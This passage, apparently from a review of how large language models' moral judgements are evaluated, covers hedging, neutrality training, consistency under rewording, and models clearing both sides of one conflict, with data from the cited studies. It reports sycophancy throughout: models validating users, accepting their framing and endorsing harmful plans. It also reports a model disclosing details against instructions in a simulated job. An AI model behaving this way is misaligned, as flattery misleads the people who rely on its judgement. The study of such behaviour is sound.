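Very few of the dropped replies were neutral. Most implicitly accepted what the user had done. The table also shows that PlurPO explicitly endorsed users more often than the untrained model did, but its endorsement rate fell because it criticised them about seven times as often.

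The rule is also stricter about approval than about criticism. The judge is told to count even brief or gentle criticism, but approval affects the rate only if it is explicit. If we include implicit endorsements, the rate becomes 79% for people, 98% for the untrained model and 85% for PlurPO. PlurPO still narrows the gap with people from 19 points to 6, but the fair coin, which met the original target almost exactly, is now 29 points from the human rate.

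Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues counted only explicit stances because earlier work by Cheng, Lee and colleagues had validated this measure and linked it to users' willingness to repair their relationships. They also published the stance rates needed for the comparison above.

### A model trained to be neutral

Developers could try to stop a model from siding with the user by training it not to take sides. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this approach as a comparison. For each prompt, they sampled ten replies from Qwen3-8B, five of them with an added instruction to neither endorse nor criticise. They then trained the model to prefer the replies that their judge labelled neutral, and repeated the process three times.

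The table shows how often each model took an explicit stance. As with PlurPO, they trained a separate neutral model for each test set.

| Model | Advice questions | Harmful intentions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 11.5% | 15.7% |
| Trained to be neutral | 7.8% | 0.6% |
| PlurPO | 28.2% | 85.5% |

On the harmful intentions, an endorsement rate for the neutral model would be based on about six replies in 1,000. The judge labelled 96% of the model's replies neutral, but many were far from neutral in tone. One user admitted that they didn't love their girlfriend and had cheated on her the previous weekend. The model told them that their feelings were valid and that everyone has difficult times in relationships, but did not address the cheating. Separate language-model judges found that the neutral model accepted users' framing and validated their emotions significantly more often than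 PlurPO did. Training for neutrality was less successful on the advice questions, where nearly half of the replies still implicitly endorsed the user.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that users can take this kind of neutrality as approval. Someone who describes a harmful plan and gets help or sympathy, with no comment on the plan, may conclude that nothing is wrong with it. This is especially likely for users who expect a model to be objective and to tell them when they are wrong. The researchers cite earlier work on how people perceive neutral replies, but they did not ask users how they understood the replies from the paper's own neutral model.

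### When people decline to choose

People also hedge when a survey lets them. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked 122 participants 15 questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Sixty participants had to choose a patient. The other 62 could also answer "flip a coin", and did so 30% of the time. The table compares the two groups' votes for the more popular patient in each pair.

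| Group and counting rule | More popular patient | Other patient |
|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 83% | 17% |
| Could decline, coin flips dropped | 89% | 11% |
| Could decline, coin flips split equally | 77% | 23% |

Neither rule recovered the split among people who had to choose, and both differences were statistically significant. If the other votes stayed the same, about 71% of the coin-flip answers would have to go to the more popular patient to reproduce that split. Undecided people therefore seem to have leaned the same way as everyone else, but less strongly. An evaluator who compares a model that is free to hedge with people who had to choose should not expect a simple correction to remove the difference.

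Splitting the undecided votes equally makes sense if people flip a coin only when two patients seem equally deserving. McElfresh and colleagues describe several other reasons for flipping a coin. Both patients may seem too deserving to turn away, or neither may seem deserving enough. Each may have the stronger claim in some respect, which makes the comparison difficult. Some people do not want to "play god".

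Language models rarely chose to flip a coin in *Who Gets the Kidney?*. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so most often, but still much less often than people did. The researchers replaced the coin flip with statements such as "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information", but the models still rarely chose an indecisive option. These older models' readiness to choose contrasts with the low stance rates on the advice questions. The format may explain much of the difference, since the kidney prompts required a choice from a list and the advice questions allowed any form of reply.

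Fine-tuning on human decisions made the models undecided more often. But in over 60% of the cases where they were undecided, the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person was undecided. If people were undecided 30% of the time, as in the earlier survey, a model that gave undecided answers at random would have given 70% of them where the person had chosen a patient. The fine-tuned models may therefore have done only slightly better than chance, and an evaluator who looked only at how often they were undecided would not notice.

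### When both sides are the best answer

Chatbots have long tended to give both sides. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, a now-obsolete model, on 434 yes/no questions about controversial topics, drawing five replies to each question. The base model usually answered yes or no, while most of the chat model's replies presented both sides. The chat model's five replies were also more consistent with each other than the base model's.

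Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from distributional to Overton pluralism. The base model showed varied views only when asked the same question repeatedly, but the chat model put several views into one reply. On a separate set of 50 open-ended questions, the information the chat model left out tended to come from unhelpful replies, although GPT-4 judged both helpfulness and coverage.

Hedging is most defensible when it gives a fair account of a real dispute, since most people ask only once and a one-sided answer would show them only one side. If evaluators drop such replies, the fair account earns no credit, and if they count it as "undecided", they can penalise it unfairly. People can be deeply divided even when few are undecided, so a model that accurately reports the division may hedge far more often than people do.

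Evaluators therefore need ways to tell a fair account from an evasion. The simplest is to publish the stance rate beside every score, so readers know how many replies the score describes. Evaluators should also include clear-cut dilemmas, on which a model that hedges for good reason should take a stance much more often. PlurPO's stance rate was three times as high on harmful intentions as on general advice, while the untrained model's rate hardly changed and the neutral model's fell.

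Researchers could also keep "undecided" as a scored answer for both people and models, and compare the two dilemma by dilemma. This would reveal a model that is undecided about as often as people are, but on different dilemmas. When a reply gives both sides, someone also has to check that it describes them accurately, because the label doesn't show this. Even an accurate account may not be enough if the user has explicitly asked for a verdict. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left the neutral model out of their forum tests because a reply without a verdict would fail the task by design.

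### A test that hedging cannot avoid

Another approach puts the model in a situation where it must act or not act. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, placed nine models in three simulated jobs. In one, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for legal review before intervening. The others involve selling an upgrade to a confused elderly customer and answering questions about a financial company's use of data. Waiting for a human counts as an outcome, so the model can't avoid the decision by giving a balanced discussion.

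The researchers wrote each scenario in five wordings and at five levels of escalation, such as a larger spill or a more expensive upgrade. They ran each combination 100 times. They also wrote clear-cut versions, in which everyone affected prefers the same option and the relevant authority permits it. A model has to meet four conditions:

- Verdict stability means that rewording the scenario does not change how often the model acts.
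- Monotonicity means that as the stakes rise, the rate of acting stays the same or moves in only one direction.
- Decisiveness means that the model nearly always acts or nearly always refrains at each level of escalation.
- Pareto viability means that the model chooses the option everyone prefers in the clear-cut versions.

To calculate decisiveness, let p be the share of runs in which the model acts at one level, averaged over the five wordings. Then

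decisiveness = 1 − 4 × average of p(1 − p) over the levels

The score is 1 if p is always 0 or 1, and 0 if p is always one half. A model that always acts at low stakes and never at high stakes still scores 1, because the formula scores each level separately. A model that always waits for a human also scores 1. A model that perfectly matches a public split 60/40 by answering at random scores only 0.04, so it almost completely fails this condition.

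The overall score is the geometric mean of the four condition scores, with negative Pareto scores set to 0, so a zero on any condition makes the overall score zero. The table shows the expected scores for four invented agents. The first three ignore the extra facts in the clear-cut versions.

| Agent | Stability | Monotonicity | Decisiveness | Pareto viability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random in 60% of runs | 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 0 |
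| Acts on three of the five wordings | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Always waits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Waits unless everyone wants it to act | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent that always waits looks perfect only when the clear-cut cases are left out. Half of those cases call for acting and half for refraining, so any agent that always makes the same choice gets 50% of them right, which the Pareto score converts to 0.

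The agent in the second row always gives the same answer to the same wording, but averaging over wordings makes it look as indecisive as the randomiser, so decisiveness needs to be read together with stability. Libert and colleagues report that six of the nine models scored below 0.20 on decisiveness in the financial scenario, and conclude that the same prompt produced opposite verdicts about half the time. The decisiveness score alone can't establish that, because some of the variation may come from differences in wording.

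No model met all four conditions in all three scenarios, and average overall scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. In the financial scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always disclosed the information and had a decisiveness score of 1. But its Pareto score was only 0.43, meaning it got about 72% of the clear-cut cases right. It kept disclosing details even after the legal team had said the documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online. GPT-5.4 got every clear-cut case right but scored poorly on the other three conditions.

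Three scripted scenarios are a small sample, and Libert and colleagues present the scores as an illustration of the method, not a ranking of models. They also warn against using the scores as a training target. A model can most easily raise the first three scores by holding a firm preference whatever the circumstances, so training might produce models that respond poorly to context.

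## Repeating and rewording the same dilemma

Libert and colleagues' decisiveness score mixes variation from rewording with variation from repetition. To separate the two, an evaluator needs both a retest, which measures retest agreement, and a paraphrase check, which measures paraphrase consistency. The rates below are disagreement rates, calculated as 1 minus retest agreement or 1 minus paraphrase consistency.

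### Comparing rewording with repetition

The table shows both rates for four models that answer the airline seat question. Three appeared in the earlier example. The fourth, the partly wording-dependent model, answers "acceptable" 90% of the time for six of the ten phrasings and 15% of the time for the other four. The rewording column assumes that the evaluator picks two phrasings independently at random.

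| Model | Disagreement on repetition | Disagreement on rewording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-call randomiser | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Wording-dependent | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Partly wording-dependent | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Majority | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Flips after rewording are evidence of sensitivity to wording only when they exceed the repetition rate. Wording has no effect on the randomiser, which disagrees with itself just as often when the prompt is unchanged. An evaluator who ran only the paraphrase check would get 0.48 for each of the first three models and might conclude that they are equally sensitive to wording. The difference between the rewording and repetition rates equals twice the variance, across wordings, of the probability of "acceptable". The algebra is the same as for the gap between prompts in PlurPO's consistency check. Counting only pairs of different calls again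 avoids the small-sample bias.

The temperature setting affects both checks. At a temperature of 0, the randomiser would output "acceptable" every time, and both of its rates would fall to zero. But people who used the same model at a temperature of 1 would still get random answers.

A temperature of 0 can also exaggerate the effect of wording. Suppose one phrasing gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.52 and another gives it 0.48. Switching between them always reverses the verdict at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 it changes how often the model answers "acceptable" by only four percentage points. Evaluators should therefore run both checks at the temperature that users will get.

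### An experiment with forum dilemmas

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) ran both checks on 2,939 posts from r/AmITheAsshole from January to March 2025. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B, all now superseded. The models chose from the forum's five labels.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote each post in 11 ways:

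- Three surface edits removed a minor sentence, changed a trivial detail, or added an irrelevant one, such as a remark about the weather.
- Two changes of viewpoint retold the story without the forum's language, once in the first person and once in the third.
- Six persuasion cues added a sentence that might affect the blame, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

Each model first judged every original post three times, and its most common verdict became the reference. The model then judged each rewritten post once, and a verdict that differed from the reference counted as a flip. After excluding cases where all three original verdicts differed, the researchers had 129,156 judgements of rewritten posts.

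Two people audited 100 of the rewritten posts. Both judged that every post kept its core conflict, and both gave 94 posts an overall pass. They agreed much less about unintended changes, which one reviewer reported in 19 posts and the other in 8. Their answers matched on 75 posts, which means that both reported a change in only one post. If the sample covered the 11 edits evenly, it included only about 18 changes of viewpoint, the edits that later caused the most flips.

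### How much the small edits mattered

The researchers asked each model for 15 verdicts on each of 200 original posts and calculated the normalised entropy of each set of 15. A model that picked at random on each call, with a 60/40 split between two of the five verdicts, would score about 0.42. The four models averaged between 0.04 and 0.16, so they mostly gave the same verdict each time.

The researchers used a temperature of 0.4, which makes the model more likely to repeat a verdict. If a single word decides the verdict, one with probability 0.9 at temperature 1 has probability 0.996 at 0.4, and the chance that two calls disagree falls from 18% to under 1%.

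The table gives the results for each model. The third column shows how often three runs on an original post did not all give the same verdict. The fourth is an estimate, explained below, of how many flips repetition alone would cause.

| Model | Normalised entropy | Three runs not identical | Flips expected from repetition | Flips after surface edits | Flips after viewpoint changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
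| GPT-4.1 | 0.043 | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.055 | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.093 | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.157 | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| Average | 0.087 | 8.3% | 2.8–5.5% | 7.5% | 24.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the third column, which ranges from about 4% to 13%, as a noise floor. They conclude that the 7.5% of flips after surface edits fall largely within it. But the two figures measure different things. Three runs have three chances to disagree with each other, whereas a flip compares one new verdict with the most common of three. Suppose a model gives only two verdicts on a post, and let q be the probability of the likelier one. Then

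three runs not identical = 3q(1 − q)  
new run differs from the most common of three = q(1 − q)[1 + 4q(1 − q)]

The second quantity is always between one third and two thirds of the first, which gives the ranges in the fourth column. By this estimate, surface edits changed more verdicts than repetition would have for GPT-4.1 and Claude, and probably for Qwen. DeepSeek's flips could come from repetition alone. Even for GPT-4.1 the effect is small, at about 5 extra flips per 100 judgements. A fourth run of each original post, with flips counted in the same way, would have made the estimate unnecessary.

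Surface edits moved verdicts in both directions about equally, so they would hardly change how often each verdict occurs. A distribution-matching score could therefore stay the same even when an irrelevant detail changed the answers individual users got.

The flips were concentrated on certain posts. Surface edits produced no flips on 59% of posts, although each post had 12 chances to flip (three edits, each tested on four models). If flips had occurred at random, only about 39% of posts would have had none.

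Verdicts flipped most often on posts where the model already varied between runs. The paper's results section gives correlations between normalised entropy, which measures this variation, and flip rate from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek, but its abstract gives a range of 0.37 to 0.71. The lower figures seem safer because the researchers calculated entropy from 14 runs and counted flips against a separate run. If they had used the same run for both, one unusual verdict could have raised both the entropy and the number of flips.

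Flips were most common on posts where the model had originally blamed nobody (a reported 54.0%) and least common where it had blamed the other party (a reported 8.9%). These rates are harder to trust than the ranking because, combined with the rates for the other verdicts, they imply that at least 18% of all judgements flipped, while the paper's overall figure is 12.4%.

### When a change of narrator carries information

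Changing the viewpoint flipped 24.3% of verdicts, far more than repetition can explain. On 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same after the surface edits but flipped when the viewpoint changed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the models use narrative perspective as a cue to who is to blame.

The design makes it difficult to isolate the effect of the narrator's point of view. Third-person retellings flipped 27.3% of verdicts, but first-person versions flipped 21.3%, even though the original posts were already in the first person. In one example, the edit kept the same narrator but changed the question from "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" to "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?"

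The answer options also changed. For the original posts, the models used the forum's abbreviations to decide who was "the asshole", while for the rewritten posts they used labels such as "At_Fault". The word "asshole" may have drawn attention to character, as it may for human commenters. The researchers could have isolated the effect of viewpoint by testing the original posts with the new labels and the rewritten posts with the old ones.

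Even changing only the narrator could justify a different verdict. A first-person account comes from someone with an interest in the answer, so a sensible listener allows for what it might leave out. A neutral third-person account reads as if nobody disputes the facts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their retellings may change how intentional an action seems or how responsible someone appears, and that these differences can matter morally.

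After viewpoint changes, 1,852 verdicts flipped from clearing the narrator to blaming them, and 1,254 flipped the other way. If the models had been correcting for self-serving narrators, a neutral retelling should have made those narrators look better, so the pattern fits better with a bias towards people who tell their own story. However, the new labels could also have contributed, and the counts include the first-person versions. A direct test would be to give both versions to human judges. If their verdicts changed in the same way, the models' flips might reflect an ordinary reading of the text.

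Persuasion cues flipped 10.8% of verdicts, and these flips are even harder to classify as errors. When the narrator says that most people think they overreacted, this is weak evidence that they did. Verdicts against the narrator became 4.3 percentage points more common after cues of this kind, and that shift may be reasonable.

In another case, a man asked his girlfriend whether she was sure she wanted caffeinated tea, because caffeine gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When an edit replaced his closing question about whether he was wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him. The events were the same, but he no longer expressed any doubt about his behaviour. That might be relevant to a judgement of his character, but it should not change a judgement of only the conversation about the tea.

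### Changing the instructions

The researchers also changed how they asked for a verdict. In the standard prompt, they asked for the verdict first and then an explanation. In one alternative they reversed this order, and in another they moved the instructions into the system prompt. In a third, they gave the model only the dilemma and used another model to classify its reply.

Agreement between the structured formats was only 67.6%. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, was 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement. A retest isn't enough to show that a model is reliable. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four models under repetition, giving three identical verdicts on 96.1% of posts. But when the researchers moved the instructions to the system prompt, it changed its verdict on 39% of a sample of 100 original posts.

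Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the format of the test matters more than any edit to the story, but they tested the formats on 1,200 texts split equally among four verdicts. The most stable verdict, which blames the other party, made up 25% of this sample but about 56% of verdicts on the full set. The sample therefore had a larger share of cases whose verdicts change easily, so its flip rates cannot be compared directly with the 12.4% average for edits to the story.

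Removing the instructions had the largest effect, cutting the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator from 38.2% to 9.2%. A model that matched people's verdicts in the structured test could therefore be much more lenient in an ordinary chat. The overall flip rate of 55% is less certain, because the classifier, choosing among five labels, matched a human reviewer only about half the time. It matched people much more closely on whether the narrator was to blame.

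Models were only slightly more consistent when they reasoned before answering. Claude's extended thinking mode raised the share of texts that received the same verdict in all three structured formats by 1.4 percentage points. The share was 2.7 points higher for DeepSeek R1, the reasoning version of V3, than for V3 itself.

### Other tests of rewording

Earlier research had found models fairly consistent. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) introduced ValueConsistency, a set of about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. They tested four kinds of consistency:

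- across paraphrases of one question
- across related questions on one topic
- between multiple-choice and open-ended answers
- across English, Chinese, German and Japanese translations

The larger models, including the now-obsolete GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, were at least as consistent as human participants on paraphrases and related questions. Models were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as national parks.

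Their main measure compared the probabilities a model gave to the answer options under different wordings, without testing whether it gave the same answer when a wording was repeated. A model that picked its answer at random on each call, with 60/40 odds for every wording, would therefore get a perfect score.

The comparison with people is also uneven, because the study counts a person's answer as 100% for one option. A person who changes sides scores about 0.46 for inconsistency, but a model whose probabilities move from 60/40 to 40/60 scores about 0.07. This may partly explain why base models, which often spread their answers evenly, appeared more consistent than most of the models with further training.

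Moore and colleagues checked their paraphrases more thoroughly than most researchers do. They read all the English ones and removed three that subtly changed the meaning of a controversial question. One original question asked whether the government should provide a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, but its paraphrase asked whether it was the government's responsibility to offer one. Someone could reasonably answer yes to the first and no to the second.

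In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 scenarios to five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model answered in an instant mode, with reasoning off or minimal, and in a thinking mode. The scenarios included ten pairs of paraphrases, and every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine pairs in both modes. Madur concluded that the models were highly robust to paraphrasing.

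Ten pairs are too few to establish this. The confidence intervals extend about 20 percentage points either side, and a model that flipped on 24% of all possible pairs would still match on nine or ten of the ten tested about 27% of the time. Across both modes, the five models had six mismatches in 100 comparisons, but all 100 comparisons used the same ten pairs.

Variation between repeated answers might also explain some of the mismatches. Each configuration answered every scenario three times, and its verdict varied on up to 7 of the 100. Three of the models ran at a temperature of 0, a setting at which Madur still found some variation. Claude and GPT-5.5 ran at their default settings. All five models gave the same instant verdict on 79 of the scenarios, so rewording is unlikely to matter for many of them.

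### How often people change their verdicts

For comparison, when Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong retested people on six dilemmas, 14% of judgements switched sides and another 11% moved to or from the middle answer, "neither". A test with three verdicts would therefore have recorded changes in about 25% of cases. Over half of the participants switched sides on at least one dilemma.

The number of possible verdicts affects how often models change their verdicts, too. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, only 58% of the flips after edits changed whether the narrator was to blame at all. With two verdicts instead of five, the overall flip rate would have been about 7% instead of 12.4%.

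People are also inconsistent mainly on difficult cases. In the larger kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, participants gave their usual answer over 99% of the time when nearly everybody agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on contested comparisons. They took longer when they departed from their usual answer. A model whose answers vary mainly on contested dilemmas resembles people in this respect. If its answers vary just as much on clear cases, it probably has a fault.

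Keswani and colleagues found that participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time. If a person departs with probability d, two of their answers to the same dilemma disagree with probability 2d(1 − d), so these rates imply disagreement of up to 11% to 32%. The rate for a typical person could be higher, because the researchers analysed only the 404 of their 1,410 participants who passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions, and those people may have been unusually careful.

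By comparison, two runs of DeepSeek V3 on the same forum post disagreed about 9% of the time, and the rate was lower for the other three models. The models judged many clear cases and ran at a reduced temperature, so these rates don't show that they were steadier than people.

The human studies also made small changes between repetitions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave the characters new names, and both kidney studies shuffled the order of the patients and their features. These studies are therefore closer to surface-edit tests than to pure retests. To find out how much a change of narrator should matter, researchers would need to give the same people both versions of a story, and also repeat one version unchanged to measure how often people change their minds anyway.

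## Two parties to one conflict asking the same model

The parties to a conflict may each ask the same model about it. Suppose Anna reclines her airline seat, Ben complains from the row behind, and each later asks a chatbot who was in the wrong. If the chatbot tells Anna that reclining was fine and Ben that it was rude, it has misled at least one of them. Repeating or rewording either person's question may not reveal this, because each of them could get the same answer every time.

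### Three requirements for per-user coherence

Per-user coherence breaks down into three requirements that an evaluator can test separately:

- A user who gives the same facts again gets the same verdict.
- Opposing parties to a conflict get compatible verdicts, meaning verdicts that could both be correct.
- If two users get different verdicts, the difference traces to a morally relevant difference between their cases.

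Retests and paraphrase checks cover the first requirement. To test compatibility, the evaluator needs both sides' accounts of the same conflict. The labels from r/AmITheAsshole make the verdicts fairly simple to compare. "Not the asshole" puts the other party in the wrong, so if Anna gets that verdict, Ben should get "you're the asshole". "No assholes here" and "everyone sucks here" apply to both parties, so both should get the same verdict.

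The third requirement takes more judgement, because there can be good reasons to give users different verdicts. For example, they may report different facts. Anna might mention that Ben kicked her seat, while Ben might mention that he had a broken knee and had asked her to sit up. The model can only judge what each of them tells it. To check whether the facts explain the difference, an evaluator can add the missing details to both accounts and ask again. If Anna and Ben still get incompatible verdicts, the model is probably responding to who is asking.

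Users may also ask a model to apply particular values. Anna could ask it to assume that passengers may use whatever they paid for, and Ben could ask it to put other people's comfort first. The model would give them different verdicts, but these would be compatible as long as each reply named the standard it used, because the same act can be acceptable under one standard and unacceptable under another.

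Following a user's values can look much like flattery, since people often hold values that favour their own side. An evaluator can tell the two apart by swapping the roles, so that Anna keeps her stated rule but now sits behind someone who reclines. A model that follows her values will tell her that the other passenger did nothing wrong, while a flattering model will side with her again.

### One hundred conflicts told by both sides

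Suppose there are 100 conflicts, and in each one party is clearly at fault. Both parties describe their conflict to a model, so there are 200 narrators. People clear the wronged party and blame the other, so they clear 50% of narrators. The table compares five invented models, and the figures for the coin are expected values.

| Model | Narrators cleared | Pairs with both cleared | Pairs with both blamed | Pairs with compatible verdicts |
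|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with the wronged party | 50% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Sides with the party at fault | 50% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Clears both in half the conflicts, blames both in the rest | 50% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Flips a fair coin for each narrator | 50% | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Clears everyone | 100% | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Four of the five models match the human rate exactly, including one that never gives compatible verdicts. If b is the share of pairs in which the model clears both narrators and c is the share in which it blames both, then

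share of narrators cleared = ½ + ½(b − c)

A rate-matching score therefore depends only on the difference between b and c. Any model that clears both narrators as often as it blames both would get a perfect score.

A model that always sides with the party at fault gives the two parties compatible verdicts, but every verdict is wrong. An evaluator therefore also has to check whether the model blames the right party.

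Item-level scoring reveals the third model's error when people mostly agree. Suppose 95% of people clear the wronged party and 5% clear the other. If the model gives both narrators the same verdict, it differs from the share of people who clear the narrator by 0.05 on one telling and 0.95 on the other, for an average error of 0.5. A model that sides with the wronged party has an average error of 0.05.

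This advantage shrinks as people become more divided. Let p be the share of people who side with the more popular party, whoever tells the story. A model that always sides with that party has an error of 1 − p, while one that gives both narrators the same verdict has an error of 0.5, so the advantage is p − 0.5. With a 60/40 split, the errors are 0.4 and 0.5. When people split evenly on each telling, both errors are 0.5, and the item-level score no longer distinguishes a model whose verdicts are always compatible from one whose verdicts never are. Choosing each verdict by coin flip would then give an error of 0 over many calls, even though half the pairs of verdicts would be incompatible. Evaluators therefore have to compare the two verdicts directly when people are divided.

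### How ELEPHANT makes its pairs

PlurPO, which cleared both narrators about as often as a coin toss would, took its paired conflicts from earlier work on social sycophancy. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used pairs to help distinguish flattery from a difference in moral standards. A model that clears someone whom most commenters blame may be flattering the user, or it may be applying different moral standards from Reddit's. But a model that applies any one standard should not clear both sides of a conflict in which somebody was at fault.

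The researchers started with 2,000 forum posts whose commenters had cleared the poster. GPT-4o picked out the ones in which the other person was clearly in the wrong and rewrote each from that person's point of view, which produced 1,591 pairs. The researchers then told the models to output only "YTA" or "NTA", the forum's labels for blaming and clearing the narrator, and counted the pairs in which a model answered "NTA" to both versions.

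They tested 11 models between March and September 2025, all now superseded. In a separate run without the restriction to two labels, GPT-4o judged whether each reply accepted the narrator's framing, meaning it didn't challenge the story's assumptions.

| Model | Cleared both narrators | Accepted both narrators' framing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% | 46% |
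| GPT-5 | 22% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 49% | 92% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 56% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 65% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 80% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 67% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 80% |
| Average | 48% | 76% |

Eight of the 11 models cleared both narrators more often than they would have by flipping a fair coin. GPT-5 cleared both in only 22% of pairs, but its ordinary replies accepted both narrators' framing in 81%. Two people in the same conflict might therefore both feel supported after chatting with GPT-5, even if it would blame one of them when forced to choose.

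The framing figures are less certain than the verdicts because they depend on a language-model judge. Cheng and colleagues found that this judge agreed well with human annotators. But Klem and Peters (2026) got a different result when they applied the same judge to newer models in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. In a sample of replies on which two human annotators agreed, the judge marked 52% as accepting the narrator's framing, while the humans marked 30%. A model that accepts both narrators' framing also doesn't always contradict itself, since both may describe the events accurately.

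### What a double clearance can mean

Clearing both narrators is strong evidence of incoherence only if the two posts describe the same events and ask the same question. In Klem and Peters's example, a 15-year-old asks whether they were wrong to get mad at their mother, who had gone to a sports bar without making dinner. In the rewritten version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go out for a "much-needed night" with coworkers. A model cleared both, and these verdicts are incompatible under the forum's definitions. In ordinary language, though, a mother can be entitled to an evening out while her hungry teenager is entitled to be annoyed. The two-label format has no option for nobody being at fault.

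The prompt that Cheng and colleagues published for rewriting the posts tells GPT-4o to change "Am I the asshole" to "Is this person the asshole for doing this to me?" A model that answered "NTA" to the new question would be clearing the original poster again, which is consistent with its first verdict. The test requires the new narrators to ask about their own conduct. In the paper's examples they mostly do, but an evaluator who reuses the pairs should check that all of them do.

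*Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a five-week course project, also found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. If the missing detail was what made the narrator look bad, the two versions contain different facts, and a model may have good reason to clear both narrators. Keeping only the faithful pairs lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, but it remained substantial.

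The forum's commenters judged only the original posts. Cheng and colleagues assume that people would endorse just one side, whatever their norms, but people who read only the second narrator's version might sometimes sympathise with that narrator too. Asking a new group of people to judge the rewritten posts would give a fairer baseline than assuming that people never endorse both sides.

Flattery may not be the main reason that models clear both sides. Cheng and colleagues also rewrote the prompts in the third person, so that the user no longer appeared to be a party to the conflict. The rate of double clearance fell from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o and from 68% to 64% for Llama 3 8B, and rose from 67% to 68% for Llama 3.3 70B. If flattery were the main cause, the change should have reduced these rates more. The models may instead have accepted one-sided accounts too readily. Anna and Ben would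 get incompatible verdicts either way, but fixing this second fault would mean getting the model to consider what the other party might say, not just to stop favouring the user.

A low rate of double clearance can be misleading as well. A model that blames every narrator would get a perfect score of zero, and so would one that never gives a verdict. One version of Llama 3 8B, trained to reduce several kinds of sycophancy, scored 0 but failed to output either label on most prompts. Another experiment trained models to favour particular values, and the best result was 23%, from a model trained to value responsibility. Flipping a fair coin for each verdict would score 25%, so without knowing how often the model blamed both narrators, it's hard to tell whether its judgement had improved.

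### Incompatible verdicts that stay the same

Klem and Peters repeated the paired test in 2026, using 1,000 of the pairs and four newer models. They compared two ways of reaching each model. Researchers normally use an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send prompts directly to the model. Most people use a chat website, where the company may add its own instructions and other features. The table shows how often each model cleared both narrators.

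| Model | API, default settings | API, temperature 0 | Chat website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 10.0% | 20.9% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | Not available | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 22.0% | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 88.9% | 43.0% |

For three of the models, double clearance was much more common on the chat website than through the API. For DeepSeek, it was almost twice as common through the API. The study couldn't identify which features of the websites caused these differences. Even so, an evaluator who tested only the API would get a poor estimate of how often two members of the public receive incompatible verdicts.

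Randomness explains little of this. Setting the temperature to 0 barely changed the results for Gemini and Claude, and raised DeepSeek's rate. Klem and Peters also submitted every pair to the chat websites three times, each time in a new conversation. In 91.4% of cases, the three attempts agreed on whether the model cleared both narrators. If each attempt had been an independent draw at the model's average rate, all three would have agreed only about a third of the time.

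The 91.4% somewhat overstates how stable the individual verdicts were. A model that blamed one narrator on the first attempt and both on the second would count as consistent, because it didn't clear both either time. But when a model cleared both narrators three times, each narrator got the same verdict every time. These models can therefore meet the first requirement of per-user coherence on a conflict while failing the second, and more repetitions wouldn't reveal the failure.

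### Training a model to argue well

Developers might hope that a model with firmer opinions would be less easily swayed by the narrator. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested a related idea, that rewarding a model for good moral arguments would improve its moral judgement. They trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 on dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*. They used a logic program to check that the two duties in each dilemma could not both be met, which ruled out easy compromises. They then paired each of the remaining 156 dilemmas with each of five ethical theories to make 780 prompts.

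The reward came from a tournament that the model judged itself:

1. The model wrote eight answers to a dilemma, all arguing from an assigned theory such as utilitarianism.
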